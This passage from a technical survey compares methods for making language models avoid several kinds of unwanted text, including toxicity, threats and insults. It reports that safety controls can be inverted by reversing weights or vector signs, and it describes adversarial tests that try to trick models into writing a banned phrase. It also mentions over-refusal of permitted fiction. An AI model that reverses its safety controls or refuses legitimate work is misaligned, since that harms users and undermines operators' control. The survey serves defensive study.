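PPLM also shifts hidden states, but it calculates a new gradient at every step. A steering vector stays the same for the whole text, so it adds very little computation. For GPT-2 Small, whose hidden states have 768 numbers, seven vectors add about 5,400 multiplications per token, and the program can avoid these by summing the vectors in advance.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with other methods on 500 concepts per test, using two sizes of Google's Gemma-2. They prepared each concept from 144 examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote the half that contained the concept, for less than half a cent in total, and the model's ordinary answers served as the other half for every concept. The steered models then answered everyday instructions, and a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for relevance to the instruction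 and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that constantly mentions the concept but makes no sense scores 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. Most steering methods did much worse. The exception was ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed and which trains its vector instead of computing an average. However, the plain difference of averages was among the best methods for *detecting* a concept, so a direction that is good for detection is evidently not always good for steering.

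Wu and colleagues also found that steering worked poorly with sparse autoencoders, networks that split hidden states into many candidate concepts without labelled examples. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes that finding, but not the advantage of supervision when a developer already knows the subject. A larger limitation for safety is that AxBench tests whether a method can put a concept into a text, not whether it can keep insults out, and the methods might rank differently on that task.

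Adding several vectors can count a direction more than once when subjects share it, as also happens with task vectors. K-Steering addresses this by training a single neural classifier on all the subjects and following its gradient during generation. According to *ORBIT* (2026), K-Steering is a static method because a developer has to repeat this training whenever the set of subjects changes. ORBIT computes its directions without training. It rotates the hidden state within the space that the vectors span, so that a direction common to two subjects counts only once.

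*Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention* (2025) introduces MAT-Steer, which learns one vector per subject and a gate that sets how strongly to apply it at each token. Training also pushes the vectors closer to perpendicular. As the number of controlled qualities rose from one to four, MAT-Steer's lead in win rate over fine-tuning grew by 5.65%, and its lead over an older steering method grew by 8.98%. Those qualities came from HelpSteer, a dataset about how helpful answers are, so the result provides little evidence about combining bans.

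*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) does include toxicity in its comparison, steering it together with truthfulness and bias. It reports gains of about 10 percentage points, similar to MAT-Steer's. But on ToxiGen, a test of subtle hate speech, MAT-Steer's published score rose from 48.1% to 57.6%, while the paper's attempt to replicate it scored 89.0% before any steering. The two set-ups must differ considerably, so similar gains don't show that the methods are equally good. Without a limit on steering strength, the new method did worse than plain averages.

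### Multiplying the probabilities of several models

*Multi-objective decoding*, or MOD, joins whole models one step later, in their next-token probabilities. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, start with one model for each objective, trained by a method such as PPO or DPO. At every step, the program chooses the token with the highest value of

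π₁^w₁ × π₂^w₂ × … × π_k^w_k

where πᵢ is the token's probability under model i and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. C3TG combines its models by the same weighted geometric mean. Shi and colleagues derive it from the formula for the best model under a reward, π_base × exp(r/β)/Z. Substituting this for each model gives

π₁^w₁ × … × π_k^w_k = π_base × exp((w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k)/β) / constant

The base model appears only once because the weights add up to 1. So the product is the best model for the weighted average of the rewards, and it needs no training of its own.

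This is exact for the probabilities of complete texts, but the program chooses one token at a time. Each model's probability for a token reflects how that model would continue the text, and the combined model will continue it differently. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this can reduce quality.

An average of rewards is also weaker than their sum. Take the invented example from the discussion of training on rewards, in which a prompt has three possible continuations:

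| Model | Harmless | Insult | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Trained against insults | 81% | 5.5% | 13.5% |
| Trained against threats | 65.7% | 32.8% | 1.5% |
| Product, weights ½ and ½ | 80.3% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Product, weights 1 and 1, base model −1 | 91.7% | 6.2% | 2.1% |

With equal weights, insults are almost three times as likely as under the model trained only against insults. The difference would be larger with seven subjects, because the insult model multiplies the probability of an insult by 0.135 before rescaling, while an equal-weight product of seven models would multiply it by 0.75. The last row shows the product of the two trained models divided by the base model. Its weights still add up to 1, and it matches the result of training on both rewards at once.

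Shi and colleagues allow negative weights but tested them for another purpose. They combined a model trained for helpfulness with one trained for safety. When they lowered the safety weight from 0 to −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, and the combined model answered a question about burning down a house. Anyone who can set the weights can therefore use a safety model to make text less safe. Steering vectors and task vectors have the same weakness, because their signs are just as easy to reverse.

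In a test with ordinary weights, they combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general answer quality:

| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 5 | 41.7 | 33 |
| Safety model | 0 | 26.2 | 45.5 |
| Quality model | 1.1 | 27.4 | 49.5 |
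| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 0.58 | 45.1 | 44 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.01 | 22.0 | 48.5 |

The first combination was safer than the coding model and better at coding and mathematics. The second was almost perfectly safe but coded worse than any of the three models alone. Changing weights takes no training, but an operator still has to test each setting.

MOD needs one model per subject, all with the same vocabulary, and each model has to process every token. Seven full models need about seven times the memory and total computation of one. Small adapters on a shared base model reduce the memory, but each adapter still needs its own pass. Averaging the weights of the trained models, as the earlier method *rewarded soups* does, would need only one pass. However, Shi and colleagues prove that the best combined model is not always an average of the weights, and when three objectives were weighted equally,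 MOD's reward was 12.8% higher than that of weight averaging.

### Looking up examples in a store

DExperts trains two language models, one to predict how toxic comments continue and one to predict how non-toxic comments continue. *Goodtriever* (2023) instead looks up continuations in stored examples. To prepare for a subject of control, a developer runs labelled comments through the base model once and records the hidden state and the next token at every position. Records from toxic comments go into one store and those from non-toxic comments into another.

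During generation, the program searches each store for the hidden states closest to the current one, and counts which tokens followed them, giving closer matches more weight. This produces two probability distributions, which the program combines with the base model's as DExperts does:

new probability ∝ base probability × (probability from non-toxic store / probability from toxic store)^α

In the "he grabbed" example, suppose "her" followed 60% of the closest matches in the toxic store and 20% of those in the non-toxic store (both figures are invented). The ratio of the non-toxic share to the toxic share is then one third. The follow-up paper, *From One to Many* (2024), uses 1,024 matches and an α of 2. With that α, the program would square the ratio and multiply the probability of "her" by one ninth before rescaling.

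With the stores, GPT-2 Large had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.22, and 4% of prompts led to a toxic continuation. They did about as well as the two trained guides in DExperts, which reached 0.21 and 3% with the same training data. Perspective scored these texts after its major changes, so the most comparable baseline is probably the 0.385 that Weng and colleagues later measured for the unmodified model. The stores also reduced toxicity when they held few examples.

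To make the system avoid threats as well, a developer adds examples of threats to the toxic store, and the change takes effect at the next search. Deleting the examples allows threats again. Developers can also edit the store as the definition of toxic changes. For example, if the system wrongly treats a football club's name as toxic, they can delete the comments responsible. No other method here corrects a single mistake so directly.

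With all subjects in one toxic store, the program makes two searches per token regardless of k, but each search covers more records. Storage grows with the number of stored tokens. Each hidden state in GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers, so storing the 40,960 toxic tokens that were enough for a DExperts anti-expert would take about 52 million numbers. If different users need different subjects, the developer must also label each record by subject so that the search can skip the ones a user doesn't need. Because the records contain one model's hidden states, a new base model requires a new store.

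Like trained guides, the stores depend on labels for whole comments, so the harmless words in a toxic comment enter the toxic store too.

### Adapters that reuse the base model's work

Separate guides are slow partly because each one reads the whole text again. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid this by giving a small network the hidden states that the base model has already computed. One kind of adapter classifies text as safe or unsafe. Another produces its own logits, which the program mixes with the base model's:

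new logits = λ × base logits + (1 − λ) × adapter logits

This is MOD's product with two models, but the second model adds little computation. The smaller adapters add less than 1%, and a larger version that copies the base model's last two layers adds about 6%.

The classifier can also decide when to use the other adapter. If it judges a request safe, λ is 1 and the base model answers alone. Krishna and colleagues tested this on Zephyr-7B, which had no explicit safety training:

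| Model | Conversation quality (MT-Bench, out of 10) | Harmful compliance (StrongREJECT, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 0.58 |
| Fine-tuned for safety | 6.37 | 0.04 |
| Two small adapters | 6.89 | 0.04 |

The adapters made the model as safe as fine-tuning did, with about a quarter of the loss in quality. But the classifier checks the request and not the answer as it develops, so a harmless story opening that leads to violence would probably not activate the safety adapter.

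A new subject needs a new adapter, trained on labels or preferences. Training for classification can be very easy. On ToxiGen, a plain logistic regression on the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model ranked a toxic text above a harmless one 97% of the time, compared with 98% for the best adapter. An adapter that steers the text needs much more training. Krishna and colleagues combined at most two adapters, both for the same subject. Seven small steering adapters would add less than 7% to the computation if each added as much as it does alone, but it is unknown how well they would work together.

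### Choosing between whole candidates

The last place to join parts is after the model has written something. Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues (2026), in *Swiss-Knife*, keep the language models fixed and swap the scorers. A 3-billion-parameter model writes seven candidates for the next step of an answer. Each scorer is a small adapter on a 7-billion-parameter base model, trained with DPO for one objective, and it scores a candidate by

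score = (β / number of tokens) × Σ (log scorer's probability − log base model's probability)

This is the reward that DPO learns implicitly, averaged over the candidate's tokens. The program then combines the scores:

combined score = w₁ŝ₁ + w₂ŝ₂ + … + w_k ŝ_k

Each ŝ is a scorer's score minus its average over the seven candidates, divided by its standard deviation. A tournament then compares candidates in pairs, and half of each comparison depends on their fluency as measured by the drafting model. Finally, the program draws the winner at random, with better odds for candidates that placed higher.

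Dividing by the standard deviation matters because the scores from separately trained scorers are on different scales. In the experiments, the harmlessness scorer's values varied about six times as much as the honesty scorer's. Without the division, three equal weights would give harmlessness 52% of the influence, helpfulness 39% and honesty 9%. When Karmakar and colleagues removed the division, the average honesty rating dropped from 0.66 to 0.41, while safety hardly changed.

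For a ban, however, this correction has a serious drawback because it keeps only the differences between the seven candidates. If all seven contain a threat, the mildest one still gets a good score, and the program has to choose one of them. A candidate that contains a threat can also be chosen because it scores well on other objectives. SF-Gen avoids this dilution by taking the minimum. Karmakar and colleagues suggest using a fixed threshold to exclude harmful candidates before the draw.

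They report that changing a scorer takes 0.05 milliseconds. That is the time to switch from one finished adapter to another in memory. It includes neither training the adapter nor collecting the preferences to train it on, and generation itself is slow:

| Method | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Base model | 24.5 |
| MOD | 8.1 |
| Swiss-Knife, one scorer | 4.8 |
| Swiss-Knife, three scorers | 2.1 |

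A 200-token answer would take 8 seconds with the base model and 94 seconds with three scorers. Each additional scorer adds about 0.13 seconds per token, so seven scorers would slow generation to roughly one token per second. MOD's speed is almost exactly a third of the base model's, as expected with three models.

Changing the weights also had surprisingly little effect when Karmakar and colleagues tried seven settings on 120 prompts, with another language model as the judge. The requested weights had no statistically significant relationship with the results. With only the honesty scorer active, honesty was 0.649, while in the three settings with that scorer switched off, it was 0.651, 0.680 and 0.694. Averaged over all settings, quality was 0.80 and honesty 0.68, compared with 0.70 and 0.65 for the base model, but safety was slightly lower, at 0.964 against 0.975.

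Karmakar and colleagues nevertheless argue that the scorers clearly drive generation, since silencing one lowers the score on its objective by 0.246. But that figure comes from the test that didn't correct for scale, and that test disturbed all the scorers at once. The gain over the base model is also hard to interpret, because a different model, already tuned to follow instructions, generates Swiss-Knife's candidates, and the comparison includes no result for that model alone.

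In the same experiment, rewarded soups responded much more to the weights placed on the objectives. The method's safety score ranged from 0.910 to 0.998, and its quality score ranged from 0.716 down to 0.408, with the lowest quality when harmlessness had all the weight. An operator who wants a setting that visibly changes the text might therefore prefer averaging model parameters, which also adds nothing to generation time.

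Swiss-Knife's most relevant toxicity result comes from a separate test on 125 prompts, with harmlessness as the only objective. Average toxicity was 47% lower than with a simpler way of choosing between the same candidates (0.047 instead of 0.089), and the number of highly toxic answers was four instead of nine. These reductions are not relative to the unmodified model. Karmakar and colleagues add that evasive answers may account for some of the reduction.

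### Which methods avoid training

| Method | What a new subject needs | Gradient training | Extra work per token with k subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vectors | a fine-tuned copy of the model | whole model | none |
| Steering vectors from averages | two sets of examples | none | k vector additions at most |
| K-Steering | a new classifier for the whole set | small part | gradient steps |
| MAT-Steer | a vector and a gate | small part | k gated additions |
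| MOD | a model tuned for the subject | whole model or adapter | k passes instead of one |
| Goodtriever | examples in the store | none | two searches |
| Safety adapters | a new adapter | small part | under 1% to 6% each, if costs add up |
| Swiss-Knife | a scorer trained on preferences | small part | k scores for each of seven candidates |

Only Goodtriever and steering vectors computed from averages can add a new subject without training. The other methods either train a smaller part or, like task vectors and MOD with full models, fine-tune the whole model. K-Steering has to retrain its classifier whenever the set of subjects changes. Task vectors, MOD and Swiss-Knife save work on combinations, because seven subjects take seven training runs instead of one for each of their 127 possible combinations. These three methods can change the mix of existing subjects without retraining, but they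 need training to add a subject.

Avoiding gradient training may also save little time, since DExperts needed only about three minutes of it. An operator still has to define the subject, collect examples and test the result. In AxBench, a written request in the prompt gave better control and needed no labelled examples.

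## Stating the subject in words

A written request such as "do not threaten anyone" changes the base model's next-token probabilities, much as CTRL's control codes do. A developer has to train the model on each code, but the word "threat" already appears throughout an ordinary model's training data. Adding a new subject then takes one sentence, provided that the model can recognise the subject from that sentence and acts on it.

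### Describing the unwanted text

GPT-2 learned to continue text, not to follow requests. Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, got round this by describing the text they did *not* want. Their program puts a sentence such as "The following text contains a threat:" in front of the text so far, which makes threatening words more likely. It runs the base model with and without this sentence and compares the two probabilities of each token w:

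Δ(w) = p(w | text so far) − p(w | description, text so far)

new probability of w ∝ p(w | text so far) × α

If Δ(w) is zero or positive, α is 1. If Δ(w) is negative, α is e^(λΔ(w)), with a minimum of 0.01 in the experiments. The number λ sets the strength of control.

This method, Self-Debiasing, gets a forecast from the base model without training a guide. If the model understood the description perfectly, Bayes' rule would give

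p(w | description, text so far) / p(w | text so far) = p(threat | text so far, w) / p(threat | text so far)

where p(threat | …) is the probability that the finished text contains a threat. FUDGE and RECT each train a network to estimate this kind of probability. However, Self-Debiasing uses the difference between the two token probabilities and not their ratio, which distorts the forecast.

In the two-token version of the "grabbed" example, "her" has a base probability of 70% and leads to violence in 60% of texts, while "his" leads to violence in 5%. With a description of violence in front of the prompt, an ideal model would raise "her" to 97%. The difference is −0.27, so with λ at 10 the program multiplies the probability of "her" by 0.07, which leaves it at 14% after rescaling. Exact conditional sampling would give it about 50%. By contrast, the program suppresses rare words too little.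 Suppose a description raises a slur from 0.1% to 1%. A tenfold rise is strong evidence, but the difference is tiny, so with λ at 10 the slur loses only 9% of its probability before rescaling.

Schick and colleagues had several reasons for describing the unwanted text instead of asking for harmless text. Language models of the time often misunderstood negation. Even a human reader would expect a text introduced as "not racist" to have something to do with racism, so the introduction would make a sentence about the weather less likely. Describing unwanted text also makes it easy to combine subjects. The program computes Δ for each description and uses the lowest, much as SF-Gen uses the lowest value. But each description needs its own pass through the base model, so six subjects take seven passes per token.

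They tested GPT-2 XL on the especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with six of Perspective's definitions, slightly reworded, as descriptions. The table gives the share of continuations with each subject, and perplexity on Wikipedia text:

| | Toxicity | Threat | Identity attack | Average of six subjects | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 61.1% | 16.2% | 18.2% | 39.4% | 17.5 |
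| DAPT | 51.5% | 12.7% | 14.3% | 32.8% | 18.8 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 10 | 45.7% | 11.3% | 13.0% | 28.8% | 17.6 |
| Self-Debiasing, λ = 100 | 29.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% | 17.6% | 21.4 |

RECT's guide for general toxicity did much better on toxicity (10.1%) than Self-Debiasing with λ at 100, but slightly worse on threats (8.3%). Both started from the same figures. For threats, Self-Debiasing needed only the description "a threat" and no training data. On 100 of the prompts, human raters found 39% of the ordinary continuations toxic, compared with 20% of those with λ at 100, and they rated the controlled text as slightly more fluent.

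The method can only suppress what the base model recognises. Schick and colleagues measured this by asking models whether a text contained each of six subjects. GPT-2 Small did no better than chance on any of them, GPT-2 XL was right 73% of the time on average, and the largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87% of the time. Unexpectedly, leaving out the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" made almost every model much less accurate, while most other changes to the wording made little difference.

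The rule itself also has a gap, because it penalises only words that the description makes *more* likely. In one prompt, a police report quotes a man who swears at a mother and adds "and I". GPT-2 XL continued with a repeated death threat, and it wrote exactly the same text with λ at 10, probably because the threat was already so likely that the description could hardly raise its probability.

Cao and colleagues later tested Self-Debiasing on GPT-2 Large with their 10,000 toxic prompts. Expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.66 to 0.56, compared with 0.35 for SF-Gen.

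### A direct request to GPT4All-J

Models that developers have trained to follow instructions can take a ban directly. In their 2023 preprint, Cao and colleagues asked GPT4All-J, the six-billion-parameter model on which they also tried SF-Gen, to continue toxic sentence openings. The instruction told it to avoid language that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and warned that violations "will not be accepted". Separate instructions covered insults, threats and sexual content. The scores are expected maximums:

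| | Toxicity | Insult | Threat | Sexually explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Instruction | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| SF-Gen | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

The instruction reduced toxicity by 19%, while SF-Gen reduced it by 51%. Cao and colleagues concluded that prompting falls short, which was true of this model in 2023. They tried one wording per subject, and all four wordings were negations of the kind Schick and colleagues had avoided. The result is weak evidence about 2026 models. By early 2025, a written request was the most effective method in AxBench, though AxBench didn't test instructions to avoid something.

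OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a more recent test of a ban. OpenAI told its open-weight gpt-oss models never to write a specific phrase, such as "access granted", in a system message, which takes priority over user messages. It then tested them with user messages designed to trick them into writing the phrase. The larger model avoided it in 91% of cases and the smaller one in 79%. Because the banned phrase is exact, these failures come from weak obedience rather than a vague rule. Users who weren't trying to trick the models would presumably cause fewer failures.

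### Training a model to obey changing rules

A model with built-in safety training also has the opposite problem, since it may refuse to write threats that a novelist's system message permits. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) deals with both problems by training a model once to follow any *safety configuration* written in ordinary prose in its system message. One example configuration, for a game developer, allows slurs, threats, blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. To make the same distinction, a guide would need labelled examples of both the allowed and the forbidden content.

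To make training data, Zhang and colleagues sorted risks into eight categories, such as violence and privacy violation. A training configuration can allow any subset of these, which gives 256 possible configurations. Ten handwritten templates turn each subset into prose. They took about 39,700 prompts from two public datasets and paired each with four configurations, chosen so that the prompt would be acceptable under some and not others.

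GPT-4o, in its normal form and in a version with most of its refusals trained away, wrote several answers for each pair. Language models then judged which risks each answer contained and whether it addressed the request. From these judgments, a program computed an error:

error = α × (number of allowed risks) + β × (number of disallowed risks) + γ if the answer doesn't address the request

with α < γ < β. Suppose that the three values are 0.1, 3 and 1 (invented numbers). If the configuration allows violence, a violent scene has an error of 0.1 and a refusal an error of 1, so the scene wins. If the configuration forbids violence, the scene has an error of 3 and the refusal wins. The model can't learn which answer to prefer without using the configuration.

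Zhang and colleagues collected 122,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer contains no disallowed risk, and the rejected one has a larger error. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the preferred answers, then applied DPO to the pairs. They kept three categories (weapons, drugs and sexual content) out of training so that they could test the model on configurations not used in training.

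The score for an answer is h × f. Here h, between 0 and 1, is how helpful the answer is, and f is 1 if it obeys the configuration and −1 if it doesn't. A refusal scores 0. The CoSA-Score is the average, with GPT-4o as the judge. The test had 3,200 prompts and eight configurations, three of them new to the model:

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Score, familiar | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe | Score, new | Helpful and safe | Helpful but unsafe |
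|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration in the prompt | 0.182 | 23.7% | 2.0% | 0.091 | 14.7% | 2.9% |
| The same with five examples | 0.217 | 28.6% | 1.8% | 0.141 | 20.2% | 3.0% |
| Fine-tuned on preferred answers | 0.238 | 47.5% | 17.2% | 0.189 | 40.4% | 15.8% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 0.408 | 52.0% | 5.2% | 0.293 | 42.8% | 8.0% |

Training carried over to new configurations, where the share of answers that were both helpful and safe almost tripled, but so did the share that were unsafe. Both before and after training, about 16% of the helpful answers broke a new configuration's rules. The model improved mainly by refusing less often, which is valuable to the novelist but doesn't mean it obeys bans better. The comparison is a little unfair to the trained model, because it also answered harder requests that the original model had refused.

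The score doesn't show this, because one useful answer cancels one violation. In a second test, human raters judged answers to 200 prompts under five configurations written by hand, for clients such as a public prosecutor and a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. The trained model gave helpful and safe answers to 77% of the prompts and unsafe answers to 8%, for a score of 0.597. A different version of Llama, with human raters removing every unsafe answer, gave helpful and safe answers to 64.5% and unsafe answers to none, for a score of 0.580. An operator with young users would probably choose the second system despite its lower score.

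This second test is still the better evidence that the model reads prose. The first test's new configurations put unfamiliar categories into generated sentences, whereas experts in attacking AI systems wrote the second test's five configurations by hand, independently of the training data. When the publisher's rules excluded alcohol and the prompt asked for a story about someone opening a bar, the trained model wrote about a bar that served juice, coffee and tea. The model had the most trouble with partly acceptable requests, though there were only 21 of those.

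Removing refusals isn't enough to make a model controllable. Under new configurations, GPT-4o with ordinary safety training gave helpful and safe answers to 28.7% of prompts and unsafe ones to 1.8%. A version with most refusals removed gave helpful and safe answers to 48.1%, but 28.6% of its answers were unsafe. This version still followed instructions well in general, but it often ignored the bans.

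The training did little harm to other abilities. Llama's average on four general benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 74.3. Who may write the configuration remains a question, because the text can lift bans as well as add them. Zhang and colleagues propose that only authorised customers submit configurations, that the model's provider review each one, and that end users never get direct access to them.

### Classifiers that read the policy

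Written rules can also direct the classifier that judges the text. A conventional classifier such as Perspective's learns what counts as an insult from thousands of labelled comments, so a new definition requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that classify text according to a written policy, so the subject can be changed by replacing the policy. The models take the policy and a text, reason about how the policy applies, and return a label.

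OpenAI developed the approach for an internal tool, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model for reaching the same judgments as human experts when it applied a policy. In its main evaluation of the open models, OpenAI supplied several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the model got the label right for every one of them. The other two columns give F1, which combines the share of violations found with the share of alarms that were correct:

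| Model | All policies right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

An accuracy of 46% on several policies at once may correspond to much higher accuracy on each policy. If errors were independent, accuracy on each would be 86% with five policies and 93% with ten. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were. The extra training raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points on several policies at once, but by only two to four points on the two single-label sets.

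OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, though its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* puts the number in the thousands. These classifiers are also faster and cheaper. A written policy is therefore most useful when the subject is new, changes often, or has too few examples to train on. For example, a ban on encouraging self-harm could start as a page of text.

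This approach takes considerable computation. The model card for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* lists 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. The smaller model has 21 billion, with 3.6 billion active. If the larger model reads a 500-token policy and a 200-token answer and then writes 300 tokens of reasoning, it uses about 200 times as much computation as a guide the size of GPT-2 Small running alongside the same answer. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total compute in some of its launches. To limit this, it uses small classifiers to select content that might matter, and it sometimes runs the check while the user is already reading the answer.

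A developer could also use such a model to label texts once, then train a method that takes less compute to run. For example, a policy-reading classifier could supply the labels that TRACE and SF-Gen need for each new subject, without human annotators. Any mistakes in its labels would carry over to the trained method.

Later rivals include *PolicyGuard-4B*, from *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025), a much smaller model that checks the recorded actions of AI agents against written policies. Another, *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), tests whether an image classifier changes its verdict on the same image when the policy changes. This is a good way to find out whether a classifier applies the policy or a fixed notion of harm, and it would work equally well for text. One existing image classifier scored 62.5 on one set of policies and 39.5 on another set with different definitions.

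### Vague, long and conflicting rules

The subject is now only as clear as its wording. OpenAI advises against words like "generally" and "usually" in a policy and recommends including four to six short, borderline examples. By that standard, Perspective's definition of toxicity would make a poor policy because it uses the vague word "unreasonable". According to Techzine's *OpenAI launches tools to help develop safer apps*, OpenAI has found that developers often struggle to turn safety goals into concrete rules and end up with inconsistent policies or with filters that block too much.

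OpenAI responded by publishing finished policies for gpt-oss-safeguard, which it announced in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover subjects such as graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. The policy on challenges allows an explanation of why taking too much of an allergy drug for a viral video is dangerous, but not encouragement to try it. TRACE's per-token weights could hardly distinguish the explanation from the encouragement.

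Precise rules make a policy longer, and a longer policy can work less well. OpenAI's early tests suggest that a policy works best at 400 to 600 tokens, although the models can handle about 10,000. Seven subjects at 300 to 600 tokens each would need 2,100 to 4,200. OpenAI also found that each additional policy brings a "small but meaningful" loss of accuracy. Written subjects therefore interfere with one another too, even though this method doesn't add vectors or probabilities.

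The hardest recent test is *SafePyramid* (2026), which contains 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies with about 20 rules each. A model has to name exactly the rules that a conversation violates. The best of 15 systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did this in 54.0% of cases at the first of three levels, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third. This requirement is severe, since a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would also get only 54% of the sets right. A filter only has to detect that *some* rule was broken, but an operator who treats violations differently, for instance by blocking threats and only flagging insults, needs to know which rule it was.

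Rules can also contradict each other. A service might ban threats everywhere while the novelist's own policy allows them in fiction. SF-Gen's minimum always applies the stricter subject, which removes the need to decide precedence but also rules out exceptions. A written policy can allow exceptions if its author includes them. OpenAI tells developers to state which policy takes precedence in a conflict and to send doubtful cases to a human.

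### Steering the writer or filtering the text

An instruction or a safety configuration steers the model that writes the text. A policy-reading classifier is a filter that judges existing text, and the program then has to show the text, replace it with a refusal or generate another. If the classifier were perfect, generating until a text passes would sample exactly from p(text | subject) without any forecast. The difficulty is that this can take several attempts, four on average if one text in four is acceptable.

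Real filters miss some violations, and how much this matters depends on how often the model produces them. Suppose a filter misses 20% of threats and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless texts. If the model writes a threat 10% of the time, 2.3% of the texts that pass are threats. If a prompt leads to a threat 99% of the time, 95% of the texts that pass are threats. Schick and colleagues similarly argued that filtering is no use for a model that constantly produces unwanted text. Steering and filtering work better together because steering leaves fewer violations for the filter to catch.

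Zhang and colleagues measured one such combination, in which the trained model checked its own answers against the configuration and replaced any it judged unsafe with a refusal. Under new configurations, this cut unsafe answers from 8.0% to 4.0%, but answers that were both helpful and safe also fell, from 42.8% to 36.6%. A separate checker might catch more violations, because a model that misinterprets a rule when writing an answer is likely to misinterpret it again when checking that answer.

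Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, place the check before the answer. A separate model reads the user's request and either blocks it or writes a short risk report, which the program puts in front of the request:

input to the main model = risk report + original request

This method works even when the developer can reach the model only through an API. The quick version produces a label and a list of risk categories in one pass. In the slower version, an agent examines the request with several tools, for cases where a harmful aim is concealed by a role-play or spread over a long text. Both versions lowered toxicity and the attack success rate in the paper's tests. But the main model may not follow the risk report, and the check covers only the request, as with the safety adapters.

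None of these methods puts an upper limit on the probability of unwanted text. RECT's cap, though limited, does give a number for each token. Nobody knows in advance how much an instruction will shift the probabilities, so an operator has to measure the result. If 1,000 test conversations contain no threats, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, or 3,000 threats in a million conversations. That estimate holds only if real users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and some users will try to make the model break its rules.
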